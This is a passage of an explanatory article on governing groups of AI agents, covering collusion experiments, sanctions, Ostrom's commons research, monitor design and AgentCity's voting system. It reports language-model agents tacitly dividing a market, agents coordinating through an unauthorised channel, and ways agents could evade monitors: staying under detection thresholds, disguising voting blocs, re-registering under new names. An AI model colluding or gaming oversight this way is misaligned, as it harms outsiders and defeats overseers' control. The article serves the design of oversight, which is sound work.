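# Federations, guilds, markets, constitutions and sortition as ways of governing groups of AI agents

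## What governing a group of AI agents involves

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal. Most agents today are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how such an agent works in a loop, planning a step, acting through its tools, observing the outcome and starting again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A system is multi-agent if one agent can change what another does or knows, even if they never exchange messages, as when two agents edit the same calendar. Agents that interact repeatedly under shared rules form an agent society.

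Any group of AI agents needs a way to settle who makes decisions, who checks the work, who gets scarce resources and what happens when an agent breaks the rules. Designers have borrowed answers from human institutions, including constitutions with separated powers, federations, markets, guilds and sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot). Researchers have tested markets, rule enforcement and delegation with language-model agents, but the case for guilds and sortition rests mostly on history, theory and related computing systems.

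In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups and found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another. The main exceptions were coding tools in which one agent assigns sub-tasks to others working in parallel, and office agents that encounter each other through shared documents. Agents also form groups that nobody planned. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI found an unauthorised channel and began to coordinate through it.

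### How a group fails when its members work

Designers can learn little about how a group of AI agents will behave by testing each agent alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of group failure: miscoordination, when agents with the same goals fail to cooperate; conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, when agents cooperate in ways people don't want.

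Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on US driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either convention works when all drivers follow it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Reid and colleagues give an office example in which a chatbot passes on a travel request in plain text without naming a departure airport, the booking agent assumes the usual one, and the employee gets a ticket from the wrong city.

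Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and an overfished lake. They cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of agents shared a simulated fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. Aligning each agent better with its principal would not remove the problem, because the principals want different things. Huang, Truong and colleagues apply the same reasoning to computing time, public databases and open-source code in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, which offers a position and a research agenda rather than a result.

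Agents collude when they cooperate at the expense of someone outside the group. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and margins rose where stations had few rivals. Hammond and colleagues report a rise of 28% in markets with two stations, while Reid and colleagues report roughly 36% in markets with two or three. The algorithms were much simpler than language models and had no explicit channel for making agreements.

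Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect conflict and collusion to fade, because these problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may do more damage. This is probably the best reason to work on governance now instead of waiting for better models. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that alignment research should study the whole system of roles, incentives, observability and accountability.

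Still, governance cannot make up for unreliable agents, because many group failures start as one agent's error and spread to the others. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. Another study they cite traced only about one failure in three to miscoordination between agents.

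### Who proposes, decides, executes, checks and corrects

A governance form determines who proposes an action, who decides on it, who executes it, who checks the result, and who corrects errors. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) defines an organisation of agents as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern its behaviour, and notes that every multi-agent system has one, if only implicitly. In a free-for-all, for example, each agent proposes, decides and executes for itself, and nobody checks the result.

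A coding tool might have one lead agent and several workers. The lead proposes a plan, adopts it, assigns the work and reviews the results, and the human user makes corrections. This is quick, but if the lead misreads the task, the same mistake affects the proposal, the decision and the review. Human organisations address this problem by separating duties, so that no one can both start and approve an important action. Reid and colleagues count this among the practices that can be extended to agents without being reinvented. Törnberg would add recorded reasons and an independent appeal, but he notes that the appeal body may reproduce the first body's biases unless it is really independent.

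The answers can differ from level to level. Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily conduct, collective-choice rules govern how a group makes and changes the operational ones, and constitutional rules settle who has that power. Software might decide every hour which job runs next, while its owners decide once a year what it should prioritise. Törnberg wants humans to hold authority at the upper levels, setting the purposes and the acceptable risks, while agents choose the means. His paper offers design propositions and a plan for testing them, but this division has not yet been tested.

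### One owner, several owners, or no one in charge

How much a designer can fix depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into tiers by how much governance interacting agents share, based on the pair that shares the least.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents, sets their goals and permissions, and controls the systems they run on, so it can impose any control it wants. Help-desk agents that reset passwords are an example.

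Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common terms. The participants may write these terms together, or a mediating party such as an online marketplace may set them. The participants' interests may align, as when 13 banks joined a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift to detect fraud from shared patterns without sharing customer data. Their interests may also diverge, as when the company Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, although the suppliers' negotiators are still human. Each organisation governs its own agents and sees its own logs, so any rule that must bind everyone has to be written into the agreement or built into the shared infrastructure.

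In open environments, no authority covers all the agents. Each agent treats the others as untrusted by default and verifies what it can. Common rules exist only where participants voluntarily adopt shared standards, so this governance is polycentric, meaning it has several partly independent centres of decision.

A firm can leave the first tier without noticing, for example when a customer sends an agent to talk to a service agent that the firm built for human customers. The system then includes an agent that the firm does not govern.

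The Australian "federated" tier is broad enough to include a marketplace whose terms a single company dictates. In politics, a federation is more narrowly a union of groups that keep some decisions to themselves and hand others to a common body. Computer scientists use the word in another sense, given in the table below.

### What carries over from human organisations

Researchers have borrowed forms of human organization for groups of AI agents for decades. Horling and Lesser reviewed nine basic forms and their combinations, and described the strengths and weaknesses of each. Six of the nine matter most for comparison with political and economic institutions.

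| Form | Arrangement | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | A tree: data flows up, direction flows down | Copes with scale; suits tasks that split into parts | Bottlenecks, delays, collapse if the top agent fails |
| Coalition | A short-lived group with one purpose | Strength in numbers | Forming it may cost more than it returns |
| Team | Members put a common goal before their own | Can take on larger problems | More communication |
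| Society | Open membership under shared norms | Clear conventions, public services | Agents need extra abilities to take part |
| Federation | Each group deals with outsiders through one delegate | Matchmaking and translation; members can come and go | The delegate becomes a bottleneck |
| Market | Buyers and sellers bid | Good at allocation | Collusion; working out the winners can be hard |

They conclude that no form is best in all situations. The reason is that designers have to trade one benefit against another, even within a single form. In one network of thousands of sensors that they describe, short hierarchies tracked targets more accurately because the data went through fewer rounds of merging, while tall ones put far less computing load on any one agent.

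A decade later, Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015) surveyed the subject in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* and contrasted two approaches to design. One starts from the individual agents and lets structure emerge, as in an ant colony. The other fixes roles and rules first, then fits the agents to them. Abbas and colleagues favour the second for complex systems because emergent behaviour is hard to predict. They also relay a list of conditions under which deliberate organisation matters most, including many agents, long-running activity, shared resources and little slack.

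This older literature leaves gaps. Horling and Lesser compare the forms mainly on performance, communication and complexity. They warn about bidders who collude, but pay little attention to capture, in which the interests a governing body was meant to govern come to control it. They also leave out guilds and selection by lot.

Agents also differ from the human members for whom these institutions developed. An operator can copy an agent in moments, or replace it and give the replacement a new name with no bad record. Many agents may run on one underlying model, in which case they share its flaws and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. Dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, and it owns nothing that anyone can take away unless someone arranges it, for instance by having the principal post a deposit. For these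 reasons Törnberg treats social science only as a starting point. He proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results, which is far easier with software than with towns or firms.

### Thirty agents and one pool

Suppose that six firms each run five agents, and that all thirty agents draw on one fixed monthly pool of computing time. Call this the shared-pool case. An equal split gives each firm a sixth of the pool. If one firm's agents take double their share, that firm gets a third, and the other five split the rest equally and get two fifteenths each, 20% less than before. Every firm has the same incentive to take more, but if all six draw at twice the sustainable rate, the pool is empty by the middle of the month and every agent stalls, including any that drew modestly.

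Reid and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which an organisation's agents share a daily allowance of credits for an online service. A single owner could write a limit into each agent's instructions, but six firms cannot rely on this, because a firm that holds its own agents back loses computing time to the others. Reid and colleagues conclude that the limit has to come from the shared framework, through prices, quotas or rationing.

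The other failures can also occur in the pool. Two agents from one firm may run the same long job because neither knows the other is running it (miscoordination). The agents of two firms may vouch for each other's inflated claims of urgency, which harms the other four firms (collusion).

Each form of governance answers the five questions about the pool differently. In an auction, the agents propose by bidding and a pricing rule decides. In a federation, delegates from the six firms might vote on quotas, and under sortition a panel drawn by lot would vote on them. A guild would admit agents to the pool after a test and be responsible for those it admitted. Under any of these forms, a scheduler could release the computing time and a meter could record who used it, but someone still has to read the meter and have the power to act on the readings.

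The five criteria for comparing the forms include task performance, overhead and resistance to capture. Task performance is the useful work that the thirty agents finish in the month. Overhead is the computing, messages, delay and human attention that governing uses, and the computing comes from the pool that the agents share. Resistance to capture is how hard it would be for one firm, or a few together, to turn the allocating body to their own advantage.

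Fairness between members depends on who counts as a member. If six firms have five agents each, equal shares per firm and equal shares per agent both give each firm a sixth. But under the per-agent rule, a firm that registers five more agents raises its share to two sevenths. Dividing shares by need avoids this problem but encourages members to exaggerate their needs.

Accountability means that someone can trace a bad allocation to a person or organisation that must answer for it. Törnberg would hold the human or corporate operator accountable, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. He also insists on measuring what a group can do separately from whether it stays within its mandate, since an arrangement may improve the group's abilities while making it less likely to stay within that mandate. A single scheduling agent controlled by one firm would probably be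 the cheapest way to run the pool and might well get the most work done, but it would also let that firm decide how much computing time its five rivals receive.

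## How rules are made to bind: prompts, monitors and sanctions

Every form of governance needs agents to follow its rules, and designers have three ways to get them to do so. They can write the rule into each agent's prompt (the text that sets out its task) and rely on the agent to obey. They can make a forbidden act technically impossible, which researchers call regimentation. Or they can leave the act possible, watch for it, and impose a sanction, which is a penalty on the agent or its principal after a breach.

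In the shared-pool case, each agent's prompt would include an instruction to stay within a quota. Under regimentation, the scheduler would reject any job that took an agent over its quota. Under monitoring and sanctions, the scheduler would run the job, the meter would record the excess, and the agent's firm would lose some of next month's computing time.

Regimentation suits a quota because the scheduler can check each request against a number before anything runs. It works much less well for rules about honesty or about patterns that only show up over time. The scheduler can't refuse a false claim of urgency if it can't tell that the claim is false. A hard block also makes no exceptions, so a firm that has to fix a security hole on the last day of the month gets the same refusal as one that wasted its quota. Most groups will therefore need sanctions for some of their rules.

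Computer scientists worked on these methods long before language models. *Institutional AI* traces their history to the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995, constraints that a designer sets for all agents in advance to prevent clashes. From about 2001, other researchers developed electronic institutions, software environments that fix which roles agents can take, which scenes they can enter and which messages they can send there. In an auction, for example, an agent in the role of buyer could bid but could not close the sale. The environment blocks some breaches and attaches sanctions to others. Because this requires no knowledge of how an agent works inside, the idea suits language models. Monitoring was the persistent difficulty, because in an open system the monitor sees only part of what the agents do.

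### How two agents divide a market

*Institutional AI* compared a prompt-only rule with monitoring and sanctions in a simulated market. The market follows Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. The set-up comes from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of a product is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale.

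Two firms each sell products A and B. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while Firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its best response to the other's output (the Cournot–Nash equilibrium), it makes about 47 units of the product it makes at lower cost and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If Firm 1 instead makes only A and Firm 2 makes only B, each firm makes 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800, about a quarter more. Buyers get fewer units of each product and pay more for each unit.

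Lin and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market without exchanging messages. The agents could see only past quantities, prices, market shares and profits. When their costs were unequal, they divided the market in all ten reported runs.

Regimentation would be awkward here because no single production decision is a breach. A firm has a legitimate reason to make more of whatever it makes cheaply, and does so even under competition. A rule against dividing the market therefore has to apply to a pattern that lasts several rounds.

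### Three regimes and a governance graph

Each firm in the experiment was run by an agent instructed to maximise long-run profit. The researchers paired each of three small models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with a copy of itself and with each of the others, which made six configurations. They ran each configuration 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

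In the Ungoverned regime, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the Constitutional regime, each agent's prompt also contained a fixed text that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. The text warned that someone might monitor the agents' decisions, but nothing happened to agents that ignored it. (This differs from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles.)

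The Institutional regime added enforcement based on a governance graph, a public, machine-readable map of every status a firm can hold and every permitted move between them. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. The three levels of fine take 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Suspension shuts the firm out of the market for a set number of rounds, such as five.

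The graph also includes routes back to good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to Active by changing its behaviour, and two rounds of recovery earn it a credit that lowers its fine by one level.

Two programs, the Oracle and the Controller, operate the graph. The Oracle detects possible breaches by comparing public market figures with fixed thresholds, and it uses no language model. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at the same time, firms whose outputs stay unusually close together, products that one firm dominates, and firms that concentrate on one product. When it opens a case, published decision rules select a response. The Controller checks that the graph permits the response, applies it, and records it in an append-only log. Every round, each agent receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to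 recover.

Each rule follows a format that Crawford and Ostrom devised in 1995 to describe human institutions. It states who the rule applies to, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it (the "or else"). The prompt-only constitution had most of these parts, but its "or else" was a vague reference to regulatory scrutiny.

### What the sanctions changed

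The researchers assigned each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how much more each firm specialised, and how much more a single firm dominated each product, than under Cournot–Nash competition.

| Result over 90 runs | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
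| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Collusion fell under the Institutional regime in all six configurations, but the written constitution did not reliably reduce it. With the constitution, the mean collusion tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when two Grok-4 Fast agents competed, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents. This is not very surprising, since the prohibition was in the same prompt as an instruction to maximise profit, and dividing the market was profitable.

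The threat of punishment was not enough by itself. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Enforcement did not remove every sign of collusion either. No run under any regime scored 0, although the mild tier includes even a tiny excess over the competitive level.

It's less clear that the fines caused the improvement. The notices advised firms to "diversify across commodities" and gave them feedback every round, while the constitution never changed. Some of the gain may come from this advice and feedback. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

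The scoring is also a problem, because the Oracle detected collusion with the same two statistics that the researchers used to measure it. An agent that learned to stay just below the thresholds would score well whether or not it was competing. If both firms cut output of both products in proportion, prices would rise but neither statistic would change. Total profit was 16% lower than in the Ungoverned regime, which suggests that the agents did not simply switch to this kind of collusion, but the fines account for some of the fall.

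The setting also favoured enforcement, because there were only two firms, everyone could see the relevant outcomes, and the enforcer was trustworthy by design. The shared pool has six firms and thirty agents, and an agent's reasons for running a job may be private. The researchers call for tests with three or more firms and direct communication between them. The results are good evidence that a bare prohibition is weak when breaking it is profitable, but they are much less informative about whether this graph would work elsewhere.

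### Ostrom's commons experiments

The firms in that market answered to an enforcer they had not chosen. Elinor Ostrom studied whether people who share a resource can manage it without such an enforcer.

Her laboratory experiments put people in a position much like that of the six firms. Each round, every person divided tokens between a shared resource and an outside activity with a fixed return. The shared resource paid well when the group used it lightly and badly when everyone used it heavily. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that groups that could not talk or punish earned 37% of the maximum when each member had 10 tokens. When each member had 25 tokens, and so could overuse the resource more, groups earned −3%.

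Ostrom and her colleagues then let people talk, which reduced overuse and raised the group's earnings, as she recounts in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Standard game theory predicts that talking would have no effect, because nobody could enforce the promises people made. Mestelman and Zhang (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, read this work as a sign that users who can communicate may not need an outside regulator.

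Next, people could pay a fee to fine one another, and many did. Fines without discussion brought gains, but the fees and penalties used up much of them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, found that groups did best, coming close to the maximum, when they could talk and also chose to adopt their own system of sanctions. People seem to have needed the discussion to agree on what counted as a breach, and the fines to make the agreement last.

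Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, which ended the legal standing of local rules. The governments then lacked the money and staff to monitor use, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. Like a constitution that exists only in agents' prompts, the national rules were stated but not enforced. By contrast, a study of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that crude systems of mud, rock and timber managed by farmers produced higher yields than modern systems run by national agencies.

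From many such cases, Ostrom drew eight design principles in 1990 for shared resources that last. The right-hand column applies them to the pool.

| Principle | In the shared-pool case |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A register of the thirty agents and their owners |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Quotas that reflect when the pool is busy |
| A say in the rules for those who live under them | The six firms vote on changes to the quotas |
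| Monitors who are users or answer to them | A meter that every firm can inspect |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a smaller share, then suspension |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A fast appeal against a wrong reading |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The computing provider lets the firms set quotas |
| Nested layers in larger systems | Each firm divides its own share among its five agents |

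The first principle is probably the hardest to apply to AI agents. Ostrom found that successful groups tend to admit people who live permanently nearby, because they have a long-term stake in the resource. An agent has no such stake, but its firm does, so the firm should be the member of the pool.

### Whether agents behave like the people

Designers could use Ostrom's results fairly directly if language-model agents responded to talk and sanctions as people do. Hugo Dante's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior in Silico* (2025), supports the view that they do. Dante rebuilt the 1992 experiment with language-model agents in place of people and reproduced its central results. He then varied the models, prompts and rules, and tested the institutions under uncertainty and against adversarial agents.

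A replication of this kind warrants some caution. The 1992 experiment is famous, so the agents could be repeating findings that the model learned in training.

Other experiments have found large differences between agents and people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in standard economic games. People's contributions to a common fund usually decline over repeated rounds, but only one model reproduced that decline. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time. Every model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. The models did much better at forming conventions, which ten of the twelve managed. A prompt may therefore be enough for rules that nobody gains by breaking, such as driving on one side of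 the road.

Punishment between agents looks particularly unreliable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) placed agents in groups of four for ten rounds and let them pay to punish one another. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. Some models punished the most generous contributors from the first round, before they had anything to retaliate against. A model with 32 billion parameters did direct its punishment at low contributors.

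Results also vary by model and by the design of the game. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced the GovSim test, found that communication was critical to sustaining a shared resource, much as Ostrom found with people. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) hid the exact payoffs from agents and let them copy successful peers and punish breaches of norms. Some models sustained cooperation consistently better than others. *MASTOC-LLM*, a 2026 simulation of three herders on one pasture, tests whether agents invent graduated sanctions without prompting. In preliminary runs, the pasture collapsed in four ways.

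Formal procedures seem to help where informal ones fail. *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which one greedy outsider destroyed the stock within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. When the agents could vote by majority to return the offender's catch to the water at once, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Restitution repairs the damage as well as removing the profit. Computing time is harder to return than fish, but the pool could deduct an offender's excess from its next allocation and give it to the other five firms.

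On this evidence, a fixed detector or a formal vote with a limited penalty is a safer starting point than letting agents punish each other as they see fit.

### When the monitor makes mistakes

The size of a sanction should depend on how often the monitor catches offenders. *Institutional AI* gives a condition for deterrence, pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability that a breach leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the gain from breaking the rule.

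Suppose a firm gains an extra month's share by doubling its draw on the pool. If the monitor catches one such breach in four, the firm must expect a penalty of at least four months' share to be deterred. This assumes that the firm cares about the loss and can't avoid it by leaving. A penalty this large may also exceed anything the firm has at stake.

False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter dishonesty. If the monitor also punishes honest firms with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f)S ≥ Δπ, because honesty no longer protects a firm completely. With a false alarm rate of one in twenty, the necessary penalty rises from four months' share to five. If honest and dishonest firms are equally likely to face punishment, no penalty will deter anyone.

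Even a fairly accurate monitor will make regular mistakes in a busy system. If it checks thirty honest agents once a day and is wrong 1% of the time, it will make about nine false accusations in thirty days. This is a strong argument for graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated breaches. A mistaken warning does little harm and gives the agent time to object, whereas a mistaken suspension stops its work. Ostrom saw a similar benefit among people: a small first penalty shows that someone is watching, without driving out a member who slipped once in a bad year. In the Cournot experiment, the Controller refused 244 requests for suspension, its harshest penalty, because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

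But graduated sanctions are weak against an agent that can return under a new name, because it starts again at the warning stage and its operator can keep repeating the breach. The pool should count breaches by firm, so that a replacement agent inherits its predecessor's record. Graduated sanctions also allow an offender a few breaches with light penalties before the serious ones begin, so they suit harm that the group can repair. If a breach could empty the pool in an hour, the scheduler should block the job in advance.

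### When someone captures the monitor

If one of the six firms operates the meter, it can also deliberately undercount its own jobs or overcount a rival's. More subtly, it can choose thresholds that its own pattern of work never crosses.

The public graph and log in the Cournot experiment offer some protection against an enforcer that ignores its own rules. The researchers attached a cryptographic fingerprint to each version of the rules, so an outsider can tell which version was in force and check whether the Controller followed it. These checks would not expose false data from the meter, which the log would record as given, or correct a biased threshold.

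Ostrom's answer was to have the users, or people accountable to them, do the monitoring. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her 2009 award summarises her finding that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders do them than when outsiders do. Farmers on one canal can see each other's fields, and they lose water when a neighbour takes too much. The six firms have the same motive to watch each other, but they can't see each other's jobs unless the shared system shows them.

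Insiders can also abuse the power to punish. The majority vote that protected the fishery from one greedy outsider would let four firms in the pool take computing time from the other two. The pool could reasonably give each firm one vote however many agents it registers, cap the penalty at the excess plus a fixed fine, and let at least two firms keep separate copies of the meter readings. No firm should be able to change the thresholds alone.

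## Constitutions, legislatures and separated powers

A rule that forbids any single firm from changing the meter's thresholds is a rule about other rules. A group that adopts such rules and protects them from casual change has a constitution. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) lists four properties that make rules constitutional for a society of agents. They bind every agent, whoever built it. They govern how the group makes, amends and repeals its lower rules. They are entrenched, meaning that amending them takes a more demanding procedure than changing an ordinary rule. A mechanism separate from the agents enforces them while the agents run.

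Many texts that researchers call constitutions lack some of these properties. The prompt-only constitution in the Cournot experiment had no enforcement mechanism. In the simulated world of *Emergence World* (2026), agents need the same 70% majority to amend their constitution as to add a new tool, so the constitution has no special protection.

Ghoroghi takes the case for higher rules from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who in 1962 distinguished choosing rules from making choices under them. People who disagree about a particular outcome may still agree on a rule for such cases if nobody knows yet which side they will be on. The six firms in the shared pool would fight over who loses computing time this week, but in January they could probably agree on how to ration a shortage in June. Entrenching that rule stops the losing firms from rewriting it when the shortage arrives,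 but it also makes a bad rule hard to fix.

Under separation of powers, different bodies make laws, carry them out and judge breaches. A single body with all three powers could write a rule to suit itself, apply it selectively and clear itself of any breach. *Law in Silico* (2025) describes a simulated legal system with separated powers. Its legislature reviews the cases that agents bring, especially those where the court found that no law applied, and changes the rules if they protect agents poorly. Its court can punish only what a law forbids. But language models run all the branches, so the court may not be independent of the legislature in practice.

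### AgentCity's three branches

AgentCity, a design published in April 2026, gives each power to a different kind of decision-maker. Agents legislate, fixed software executes the laws, and people adjudicate. The design builds on *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which borrows the separation of powers from Montesquieu, Locke and the framers of the American constitution. AgentCity is for agents with different owners that find each other and trade on the open internet. Its designers worry that such a group would plan, do and evaluate its own work, and that no outsider could check any step.

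The laws are smart contracts, which are programs that run exactly as written on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). The laws come in three tiers.

| Tier | Written by | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contracts | People | Who may take part, and what the group is for |
| Meta-contracts | People | The procedures for legislating, executing and judging |
| Operational contracts | Agents | How to divide a task, who is qualified, the budget, the deadline and the quality standard |

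Agents can change only the operational contracts. This gives them wide power over the work, but they can't change the institution's rules, for example by lowering a quorum or making bad reputations fade faster.

A law passes through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** An agent proposes a way to break a goal into tasks. At least five agents must sponsor it.
2. **Deliberation.** A clerk agent publishes data on past performance, and the agents take a straw poll. They then debate for up to three rounds, in random speaking order, and must give their reasons.
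3. **Vote.** At least 60% of the agents must take part. Each has one vote and ranks all the options.
4. **Constitutional review.** Software checks that the winning proposal stays within budget, asks for capabilities that agents actually have, keeps the branches separate and puts the tasks in a consistent order.
5. **Codification.** Another clerk agent copies the proposal's terms into a standard template. It has no power to write new contract logic.
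6. **Deployment.** Software compares each term of the contract with the approved proposal and rejects the contract if anything differs.

If a task is still too big for one agent, its deployment opens a new round of legislation for the parts.

The constitutional review applies regimentation to lawmaking by blocking unconstitutional laws before they take effect, instead of striking them down later. Like any hard block, it misses what it can't measure, so a law might well pass even if it had needless requirements that only one owner's agents could meet.

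Once a law is in force, agents bid for the tasks. By default, quality counts for 60% of a bid's score and price for 40%. Before anyone evaluates the work, the winning agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, which prevents it from altering the log afterwards. Software then checks the agent's behaviour and output. Contested cases go to a panel of at least five people, which excludes anyone whose agents are involved. Penalties fall on the agent's human owner.

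### How AgentCity looks for voting blocs

One vote per agent gives an owner a reason to register more agents. AgentCity requires a deposit for each registration, which makes extra votes more expensive. It also uses the ranked ballots to look for agents that vote together.

The main measure of how similarly two voters rank the options is Kendall's τ. It is the share of pairs of options that both voters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and 0 on average for random ones. Five agents that follow the same instructions form ten pairs of voters, each with a τ of 1. If a suspected bloc holds enough votes to matter, AgentCity delays the proposal.

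An exact match between two agents' rankings is more suspicious when there are more options. With 20 options, an exact match (τ = 1) is more than six standard deviations above the average for random rankings, but with five it is only about 2.4 above. Five options allow 120 rankings, so if 100 agents voted at random, about 41 of their 4,950 pairs would match exactly. Honest agents that run on the same model and read the same performance data will often agree more than random voters would, so a threshold strict enough to catch blocs could also flag many honest voters.

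Members of a careful bloc can also avoid matching rankings by all putting one proposal first and shuffling the rest. AgentCity acknowledges that small blocs may escape detection, and that a bloc that coordinates only on the most important votes may never be found.

### What AgentCity has not shown

The April paper reports no main results. It sets out 23 pre-registered hypotheses, meaning predictions fixed before the experiment, for a simulated economy of 200 agents over 200 rounds. The plan compares four arrangements: no rules, rules in prompts, enforced contracts, and the full system with simulated human judgement. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents join, five of them instructed to vote identically, and 20 of the most reputable agents leave.

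The designers predict that the full system will complete more than 80% of its project milestones and the ungoverned one fewer than 40%. They also predict that the detector will catch at least 80% of blocs of five or more within two rounds of legislation, although identical rankings are the easiest case to catch. In April, only pilot studies with five agents were complete. Five months later, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) still described AgentCity as having no completed evaluation.

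It also has acknowledged gaps. The design assumes that the four clerk agents, which handle registration, debate, evidence and drafting, are all trustworthy. If most of the legislating agents turn hostile and the human panel is also compromised, no defence remains, and the agents would pass harmful contracts that the software would enforce. Unlike a human official, who can refuse an unlawful order, fixed software has only the protections that someone wrote into it in advance.

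Governing also costs money. Under the default settings, AgentCity's treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to keep adjusting the fees or payments.

### How the voting rule changes the winner

AgentCity counts its ballots with Copeland's rule, which compares options two at a time and gives each option one point per win and half a point per tie. Most systems of language-model agents use simpler methods. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 such systems and found that nearly all those that made group decisions either let one agent decide or used plurality, in which the option with the most first choices wins.

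Suppose that the thirty agents in the shared pool rank three ways to allocate computing time.

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | First come, first served | Equal quotas | Longest backlog first |
| 10 | Longest backlog first | Equal quotas | First come, first served |
| 8 | Equal quotas | Longest backlog first | First come, first served |

Under plurality, first come, first served wins with 12 votes, even though 18 of the 30 agents like it least. Under Copeland's rule, equal quotas win, because they beat first come, first served by 18 to 12 and the backlog rule by 20 to 10. Instant-runoff voting eliminates equal quotas, which have the fewest first choices, and transfers their eight votes to the backlog rule, which then wins by 18 to 12. The agents' preferences are the same each time, so whoever picks the voting rule can pick the winner, which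 is a good reason to put the voting rule in the constitution.

Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Under plurality, the ten backlog supporters could avoid their last choice by switching to equal quotas, which would then win with 18 votes. Every deterministic voting rule that lets at least three options win, and that isn't a dictatorship, can be manipulated this way in some election. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026).

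Some rules make manipulation harder than others. If the backlog supporters tried to defeat equal quotas under Copeland's rule by ranking equal quotas last, each option would win one comparison. AgentCity breaks such ties in favour of the option whose worst defeat is narrowest, which here is first come, first served, the option the backlog supporters like least.

Copeland's rule is not always safer, because which rule best resists manipulation depends largely on the number of options. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, modelled groups of voters who coordinate and found a sharp threshold for each rule: manipulation usually succeeds when opinion is scattered and usually fails once enough extra weight falls on one ranking. A legislature that votes on three options one month and twelve the next may therefore have no single best rule.

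It's also unclear how often agents would try to manipulate a vote. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test of 600 small elections in which a program finds every false ballot that would get the voter a better outcome, but they have not yet reported results for any language model.

### What happens when agents vote

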